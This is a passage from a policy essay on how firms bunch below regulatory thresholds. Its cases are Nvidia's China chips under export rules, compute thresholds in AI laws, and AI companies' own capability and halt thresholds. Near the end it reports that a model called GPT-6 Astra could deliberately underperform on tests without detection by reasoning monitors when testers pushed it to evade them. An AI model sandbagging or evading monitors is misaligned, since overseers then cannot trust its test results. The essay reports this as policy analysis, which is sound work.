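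The processing power that Nvidia left unchanged mattered far more than what it cut. By the rule's measure, an H800 has 3.2 times the processing power of an A100. If the rule had limited processing power to the A100's level, the same run would have needed about 6,500 chips, or six months instead of two with the original number of chips.

The controls still had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

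### A new measure in 2023

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the rule after learning that some chips it didn't cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new version no longer counted link speed, as the National Law Review notes. It required a license for any data-center chip with a processing performance score of 4,800 or more, which included both the A800 and the H800.

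A chip with processing of only 1,600 also needed a license if its performance density was 5.92 or more, where

performance density = processing / chip area in square millimeters.

Suppose a company divides an 800 mm² chip with processing of 4,800 into three equal parts and sells them separately. Each part has processing of 1,600, far below the main limit, and a customer can buy three to get the original total. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called this kind of evasion "chiplet workarounds". But each part keeps the original density of 6, so it still needs a license. To get under the density limit, a company has to spread the same processing over more silicon, which costs more.

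The Bureau of Industry and Security also expected chips to appear just below the new limits. Its summary describes a notification requirement for chips "just below the restricted threshold". For data-center chips, the requirement began at processing of 2,400 if density was at least 1.6, or at 1,600 if density was at least 3.2. An exporter had to notify the government, which took up to 25 days to decide whether the chip needed a license. Chips for other uses, such as gaming, were exempt at any density if their processing was below 4,800.

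### The H20 and RTX 4090D

Nvidia designed its next data-center chip for China, the H20, to fall below the whole band. According to specifications that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, the chip's processing was 2,368, or 1.3% below the band's lower limit of 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. The H20 used the same silicon design as the H100, with most of its processing disabled.

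The RTX 4090D was a version of Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090. The original had a processing performance of about 5,280, so Nvidia had to at least notify the US government before sending it to China. For the 4090D, Nvidia disabled about a tenth of the processing units, which lowered the figure to about 4,710. The card's performance density was still well above 5.92, so it depended on the exemption for chips not meant for data centers.

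| Rule | Limit | Product | Measured value | Left uncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Link speed of 600 GB/s | A800 | 400 GB/s | Processing of about 4,990 |
| 2022 | Link speed of 600 GB/s | H800 | 400 GB/s | Processing of about 15,800 |
| 2023 | Processing of 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 | Link speed of 900 GB/s, memory speed of 4,000 GB/s |
| 2023 | Density of 3.2 | H20 | About 2.9 | As above |
| 2023 | Processing of 4,800 (not for data centers) | RTX 4090D | About 4,710 | Memory size and speed |

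The link speeds are the best evidence that the rules shaped these designs. Nvidia cut the link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s for the H800, when the export rule counted it, and restored it to 900 GB/s for the H20, when the rule no longer did, even though the H20 had only 15% of the H100's processing power. Similarly, the weights at which Japanese carmakers clustered their cars moved when the government shifted its weight steps.

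Nvidia also came closer to the limits on processing than it had come to the limit on links. Customers pay mainly for processing, so a wide margin on processing would probably have lost Nvidia more sales than a wide margin on links.

The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which runs at 3,350 GB/s. To write each token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and this is often the slowest step. If a model takes up 40 GB, an H20 can read it at most 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times. The H20 could therefore produce text for a single user about a fifth faster than the H100, even though it was meant to be a weaker version of that chip. The H20 was much worse at training, which depends more on processing speed.

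### The Commerce Secretary's warning

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers at a defense forum in California that if they redesigned a chip around a particular "cut line" to give China AI capabilities, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

The warning does not seem to have changed Nvidia's plans. It launched the RTX 4090D within the month and sold the H20 throughout 2024. Its revenue from China was about $17 billion in the financial year to January 2025, though not all of that came from the H20.

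The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, sixteen months after the warning and under a new president. Nvidia told investors that the license requirement also applied to any chip matching the H20's memory speed or link speed, the two features Nvidia had not reduced. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. The administration reversed its decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

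A threat to move the limit will deter a company only if it expects to lose more from the change than it can earn beforehand. Nvidia had more than a year of sales before the government acted.

### Licenses for the H200

In January 2026 the government loosened its policy much further. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), it would consider applications case by case to export chips with processing below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's processing.

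AMD's MI325X has a processing performance of about 20,900, less than 1% below the new limit, but this is not bunching, because AMD was selling the chip before the rule existed. The government therefore seems to have set the limit to let the chip through. A product just below a threshold is evidence of avoidance only if its maker knew the threshold when designing it. Companies can also influence where a threshold is set. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the rule change followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

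The January rule also leaves little room for another chip made only for China. According to its summary, it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it came out. Exports of each chip to China, measured by total processing power, may not exceed half of what American customers have received, so a chip sold only in China could not be exported there at all. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, whereas the 2022 and 2023 rules relied on figures in the manufacturer's brochure.

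Few of the licensed chips reached China at first. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes records of licenses granted from December 2025 to May 2026, all marked as not yet shipped. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In August it let in the first deliveries under its own licenses (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

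Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne. It did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

### A limit on remote access

The limits on exports to China also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a total processing performance of more than 12,000,000. About 760 H200s would reach that figure.

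The new limit applies to a whole data center, so redesigning a chip won't avoid it, but dividing a data center might. The rule therefore counts data centers as one if they share resources over a network. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Some British businesses near the VAT threshold similarly split in two to stay below it.

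### Whether AI models could land as precisely

Before manufacturing a chip, Nvidia could calculate whether it would need an export license, because the government had published both the formula and the limit. An AI developer may not have that information about a halt trigger, which might have no published number or might depend partly on private tests.

Nvidia also had direct control over what the rules measured. It could disable a tenth of a chip's processing units and know in advance that processing power would fall by about a tenth. An AI developer chooses a model's size, data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), but learns what the model can do only by testing it afterward. It would therefore be much easier for a developer to stay just below a limit on training compute than a limit on capability.

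A developer could get around part of this problem by copying how Nvidia made the H20. It could train a model at full strength, test it, and then suppress dangerous abilities until the released version scored just below the trigger. This would work only if the rule applied solely to released models. Further training can also restore suppressed abilities, whereas Nvidia's spokesperson said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

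The commercial incentive to stay just below the limit would probably be stronger for AI models than for chips. Nvidia redesigned its chips to sell them in one country, while a developer just below a halt trigger could sell its model in every country where the trigger applied, and its competitors would face the same limit.

The chips therefore support the second prediction about AI developers more strongly than the first. Nvidia needed precise control to get within 2% of a limit on processing, but to give the H20 fast links and memory, it only needed to know that the rule did not count them. Similarly, a developer that can't predict its model's exact score can still see which abilities the official tests don't measure.

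## Training-compute thresholds in AI laws

The first laws on advanced AI models count training compute, which a developer can plan about as exactly as Nvidia planned the speed of its chips. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic. For a language model, a common approximation is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the same model below 10²⁵, its developer could stop training after 4.1 trillion tokens.

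Developers therefore know these thresholds in advance and can control how much training compute they use. Bunching just below a threshold also requires the burden to rise sharply there, and these laws add a much smaller burden than a halt trigger would.

### Duties above each threshold

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission. The notice is due within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of the developer learning that it will (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*).

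The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

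California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has some basic duties. Those who also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have additional duties. New York's RAISE Act will use the same two tiers. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* gives its start date as 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
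|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Enforceable |
| SB 53, lower tier | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force |
| SB 53, upper tier | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | As above, plus publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | In force |
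| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Not yet in force |

A federal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which President Biden introduced in 2023, ended when President Trump revoked the order that contained it.

In California, the short report covers items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in the upper tier. The European duties and fines are heavier, but developers can avoid the fines by complying.

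None of these laws makes a developer stop at the threshold. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, included a provision for shutting models down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan omit the provision. Researchers have proposed stricter rules for international agreements. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

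Staying below the European threshold doesn't guarantee an exemption, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. A developer that trained a very capable model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might still face the same duties.

### Looking for a spike

Researchers could test for bunching under these laws much as they would for French firms, but they would group models by the logarithm of training compute, with each group covering, say, one doubling. More models just below 10²⁵ than a smooth trend predicts, and fewer just above, would suggest that developers were avoiding the threshold.

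Nobody appears to have published such a test. The best data for one comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP runs to about mid-2025 and includes 33 models, 25 of them with a numerical estimate of training compute.

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| 2 to 4 × 10²⁵ | 10 |
| 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
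| 8 to 16 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| 16 to 32 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| 32 to 64 × 10²⁵ | 1 |

There is no obvious gap just above the European threshold. Six of the models have estimated training compute between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range a developer trying to avoid the rule would most want to stay out of.

This is weak evidence that developers ignored the threshold, because some of the models are too old to have been affected by it. Inflection announced Inflection-2, trained with 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in November 2023, the month before European lawmakers agreed on the final Act. Its successor, Inflection-2.5, is on the list only because Epoch AI assumed that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed. Epoch AI therefore raised its figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵ from the 8.4 × 10²⁴ implied by Inflection's statement that the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute.

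Models just below the threshold are harder to examine. Epoch AI names 22 more models that it believes are below 10²⁵, though it can't rule out that they are above it. That is more than twice the nine in the first row of the table, but not all 22 belong in the group just below the threshold. Some are listed because too little is known about them to estimate their compute. Small models also outnumber large ones whether or not there is a law.

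Around 10²⁶ FLOP there is even less sign of bunching. None of the estimates falls between 6.4 × 10²⁵, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and 10²⁶. The first model known to have crossed the threshold was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, more than four times the threshold. Biden's order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ until Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes 100 days as typical of training runs like Grok-3's, so xAI almost certainly began training it while the order was in force.

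### Why bunching could go unnoticed

The estimates are too rough to show where most models fall. When a developer publishes too little information to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI infers it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Suppose ten developers all stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the errors in estimating their compute followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On average, fewer than three of the ten models would appear in the group between 5 and 10 × 10²⁴. Between four and five would appear above the threshold, where they would look like evidence that developers do not try to stay below it.

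Direct estimates are more accurate, but the most important companies often publish the least information. The plausible range for the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which covers almost the whole gap between the European and Californian thresholds. The range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could be above or below California's threshold.

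The list also has too few models to reliably show an excess just below the threshold. If the smooth curve predicted 12 models in that group, random variation would often move the count by three or four, so an excess of fewer than seven could easily be due to chance. With benchmark-based estimates, about 26 models would have to stop just short of the threshold to produce a visible excess of seven, and the whole list has only 33.

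The distribution of AI models by training compute is uncertain because, as Epoch AI found, it changes considerably from year to year. Basing a projection on one unusual year instead of another can change the predicted number of models by up to a factor of two. By contrast, economists studying French firms have data on hundreds of thousands of them, and the distribution of firm sizes hardly changes from one year to the next.

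The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, which should improve the count of models above the Act's compute threshold. But developers need not notify the Commission about models just below it, so researchers would still lack data on those models, just as American merger authorities lack data on deals just below their reporting threshold.

Most of the leading developers also had little reason to stay below the thresholds. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year. By February 2025, a developer that stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP would have used less than a fortieth of the compute that xAI used to train Grok-3. No company competing with xAI would accept that disadvantage to avoid evaluating a model and writing reports about it, especially since most of them already did both.

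The calculation is different for a smaller company whose next model would only just pass the threshold. If any developers have bunched below 10²⁵, they are probably in this group, and their behavior is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to a halt. The lack of a visible spike is weak evidence too, because French employers bunched at a threshold that cost them something to cross, while the cost of crossing these thresholds has been small for a frontier developer compared with the value of a stronger model.

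### Other reasons to use less training compute

A developer may stay below the threshold without trying to avoid it. Many developers now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to its training compute. Erben and colleagues give OpenAI's o1 as an example. They also mention training on text written by other models. Both methods have weakened the link between training compute and capability, and developers have good commercial reasons to use them.

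Developers also make small models because these are cheaper and faster to run. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were each trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI sold them alongside larger models that Epoch believes were above the threshold, so OpenAI was clearly not trying to avoid the rule.

Training DeepSeek-V3, the model trained on Nvidia's H800s, took about a third of the compute set as the European threshold. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula above. DeepSeek's shortage of advanced chips explains the low figure better than the AI Act does.

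*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get more capability from the same training compute. A developer can train an existing model further, reuse what another model has learned, enlarge a smaller model, or use more compute when the model runs. These are ordinary engineering methods, but each could also keep a capable model below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither the AI Act nor Biden's order tied any duty to compute used after training.

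The rule therefore counts training compute but not run-time compute. Developers have shifted a great deal of effort to run-time compute, as the second prediction says they would, but they would probably have done so without any law. Separating the law's effect from their other reasons would require evidence like that on Nvidia's link speeds, which fell when the export rule counted them and recovered when it stopped. Europe has not changed what its threshold measures, so that comparison isn't possible yet.

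### What should count towards the total

A developer's compute total depends heavily on whether it includes trial versions, abandoned runs and the use of large models to teach smaller ones. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that a narrow count would give developers an incentive to move work into exempt activities.

Their first principle is to count all the compute the developer uses on a project, including discarded runs and any model used as a teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving discarded runs out. Erben and colleagues take an intermediate position and would count all computation that directly contributes to the released model's parameters, apart from specific exclusions.

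Casper and colleagues would allow two exemptions. The first is for models and data that others have released free of charge, because nobody can reliably find out how much compute went into them. Regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero. The second exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for threats to national security. If that work counted, a developer close to the threshold could stay below it by doing fewer safety tests.

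Under the remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, but they would have to submit an itemized report that others can audit. Regulators would update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly. They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and passing either would trigger the duties. A developer could lower one total by raising the other, for example by replacing data written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, with machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot.

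California's upper tier works the opposite way because a company must pass both thresholds. A well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue would stay in the lower tier no matter how large a model it trained. The 2022 chip rule had the same structure, and Nvidia avoided it by lowering only one of the two figures.

The paper uses DeepSeek-V3 to show how much a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek's published cost of under $6 million excluded R1, a reasoning model that helped train V3. But R1 was built on an earlier stage of V3, and Epoch AI counts the two as one model. A regulator who added their totals would count some of the compute twice.

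### Moving the threshold

Developers near a threshold can also try to get it changed, and in both American states the threshold changed before the law took effect. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. SB 53 kept the compute figure but sorted companies by revenue, with a threshold that rose from $100 million to $500 million during drafting.

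The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) attributes this and other changes to "opposition concerns". The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. The opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which both represent technology companies, but at least one AI developer, Anthropic, supported the bill.

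New York followed California with the RAISE Act. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She had already agreed with the legislature to change this test, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced it with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

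The first version of the RAISE Act would have applied in full to a company that had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, spent $150 million on compute and earned $200 million in a year. Under the final version, the same company has only the lower tier's duties, without having shrunk a model or turned away a customer. A bunching test would not detect this response, because it leaves no unusual cluster of companies below the new threshold.

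California may change its thresholds again. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change some of them by regulation, but changes now require the legislature to act.

### Europe's fixed threshold

The European threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP since 2023, although the Commission can change it without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher figure to help local companies. France's Mistral is the only developer from an EU country on Epoch AI's list, and its two models are estimated to have used 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have exempted both.

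There is also a case for lowering the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that DeepSeek's success could lead other developers to look for ways to use less compute. As of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). European lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act later that year, but in September *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

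A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models each year. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 might therefore match one that would have needed about 6 to 150 times as much compute in late 2023. If the threshold had been a halt trigger, much of its safety margin could have disappeared without any developer crossing it.

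More models are passing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 51 to 119 models above it by the end of 2026, with a median of 77, and 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

The counts so far are roughly on that path. Pistillo and Villalobos put the number at around 20 at the end of 2024, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 in April 2025, and Epoch AI had 33 by about the middle of that year. If models kept passing the threshold at a rate of 13 every six months, there would be 72 by the end of 2026 and 124 by the end of 2028. The second figure is well below the median because the pace increases in the forecast. Part of the rise to 33 may come from researchers finding models they had missed.

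The EU threshold already covers more models than some experts think useful. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold that covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could also soon cover more than 20 models. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

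Researchers might eventually use these forecasts to test whether the rules have changed what developers do, much as Jysmä and colleagues compared Finnish firms with a prediction of how they would look without the payroll tax. Epoch AI's projection leaves out any effect of regulation, and Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the rules might deter some releases. But the forecast ranges are currently too wide for that test. If the AI Act deterred a third of the 77 models expected by the end of 2026, the remaining 51 would still fall within the range.

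## Capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

The compute laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, while leading AI companies' own safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do. Some versions of these policies have required the company to stop work if it wasn't ready for the capabilities of a model it had built. These requirements are the closest thing to a halt trigger that developers have faced so far.

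*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes a policy in which a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities it could not yet handle safely and what protections each would need. If a model gains one of those abilities before the protections are ready, the company halts work on more capable models until they are. Painter directs policy at METR, which helped develop this approach, and has found that such a policy also changes priorities inside a company, because managers realize that weak security could one day delay their next model.

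### Which policies required a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon needs level 3 protections, including tighter security against theft and stronger barriers to misuse. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level its models were reaching.

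OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical. A commentary from the time, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further.

The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only the High and Critical thresholds and applies them to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

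That clause is a full halt trigger, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 version did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, uses "critical capability levels" and tests that should give a warning before a model reaches one. If a warning came before the protections were ready, the first version allowed Google either to pause deployment or development or to take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

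Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide several times whether a model had crossed one of their lines.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's level 3, for weapons | Could not rule it out, added protections, released the model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's High, for biology | Treated it as crossed, added protections, released the model |
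| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model for cybersecurity | OpenAI's High | Treated it as crossed, released the model with safeguards |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's line for automating AI research | Judged it not crossed, released the model |
| August–September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's Critical, for cybersecurity | Paused some work, added protections, released the model |

### Declaring a model over the line early

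When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its level 3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. A French employer near the 50-worker threshold has a reason to do roughly the opposite and declare 49. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had made the protections somewhat easier to provide by amending its policy so that level 3 security did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders.

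OpenAI took a similar approach. It warned in June 2025 that its models were nearing its High capability threshold in biology, and the next month it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By December it was planning as though each new model might also reach High in cybersecurity. It released the first model that it treated as High in that area in February 2026.

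If OpenAI had wanted to stay below its High threshold in cybersecurity, its progress should have slowed as it got close. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Two scores on one test are weak evidence, and the threshold does not depend on this exercise. Still, the scores give no sign of a slowdown like that of the British companies whose growth weakened once their turnover was within £22,000 of the VAT threshold.

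This is partly because much of the burden of crossing the threshold comes only once, like the one-off cost that Gourio and Roys proposed for French firms reaching 50 employees. OpenAI notes in its framework that it can reuse many safeguards, so most later releases may need few new ones. A company that has built the protections for one High model has little reason to keep the next one below the threshold.

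Even the duties at High are open to interpretation. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's table lists safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. But the accompanying text links part of the danger to a separate ability, working for long periods without human direction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes only that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger these safeguards.

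### When the tests run out

For years, companies mostly argued that a model was safe because it could not do dangerous tasks. To show this, they gave it harder and harder tasks until it failed some. Painter warned in early 2025 that this argument was becoming difficult to make. METR had spent months designing AI research tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, and language models already performed about as well on them as people did in their first two hours.

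A year later, Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4.6. The threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and risks, that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for this. A model saturates a test when it scores too high for the result to rule out the ability being tested. Anthropic also reported that the model scored roughly 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and had saturated the company's cybersecurity tests.

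Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether three months of work on tools and supporting software would probably be enough to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher estimates. Each of them either had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the official result was zero out of 16.

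There was reason to follow up with the respondents who said the model could replace a researcher, since several had also said it couldn't manage a week-long task even with human help. But the system card describes no similar follow-up with the eleven whose answers kept the model below the threshold. Checking only the answers that would trigger a rule can correct errors that overstate the model's abilities while leaving those that understate them. The survey also included staff from infrastructure and general research, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of the model.

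This criticism doesn't show that Anthropic got the answer wrong, and it relies on details that Anthropic published. The company also had little to gain from staying below the threshold. Crossing it would mainly have required security that Anthropic already provided and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The same procedure would be more worrying if five answers out of 16 could stop the company's work. Anthropic expected such judgments to become "substantially more ambiguous" in future.

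OpenAI's process also depends on judgment. A staff panel, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the test scores against other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI treats its tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, since better tools may later bring out more. It also tests a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so training a capable model to refuse can't keep it below this threshold.

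A model could still hide some of its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests, undetected by monitors that read its reasoning. This happened when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI found no sign that it was generally more inclined to break rules. Even so, the result makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

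### Rivals as a reason to loosen the rules

Later in the month it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In a close race, they may seldom believe it is ahead.

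Chris Painter, who had read a draft, told TIME that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's readiness. He also worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. A further objection is that competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the commitment in 2023, and a promise to stop is only useful if the company keeps it when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage.

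OpenAI has kept its halt clause, but since April 2025 it has allowed itself to lower its safeguard requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

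The last condition is weaker than it looks because the rival sets the standard. One careless company could give every other company with such a clause a reason to lower its own standard to just above the careless company's. Painter recalls that METR's early proposals were more demanding. Under them, a company could continue past its own line if stopping would be worse, but it was expected to tell the authorities that the risk was already intolerable and press the government to step in. OpenAI's clause requires only a public acknowledgment. The company did not rely on the clause in its announcements about Astra.

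### A self-improvement line that may never trigger

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is meant to mark the point at which AI takes over AI research. A model reaches it if it either is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

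Critics argued in 2026 that this threshold would trigger far too late, and they doubted that anyone could tell when it had. The framework's example of the faster pace is a new generation of models every four weeks, compared with about every 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means six, the company could go through six or seven generations before meeting the condition, which would have taken two and a half years at the 2024 rate. Anthropic set its comparable threshold at a doubling of the pace.

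The critics also objected that OpenAI had not defined a generational improvement, said how many months count as several, or named any test for a superhuman research scientist. Estimates of how fast AI methods improve are so rough that a fivefold acceleration might be hard to distinguish from measurement error. Outside organizations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none had tested it for self-improvement.

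The proposed remedy was a halt when a model's "time horizon", as measured by an independent body, passes two months. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. This trigger would be much harder to dispute. Unlike the present wording, it would also give developers a published number to stay just below.

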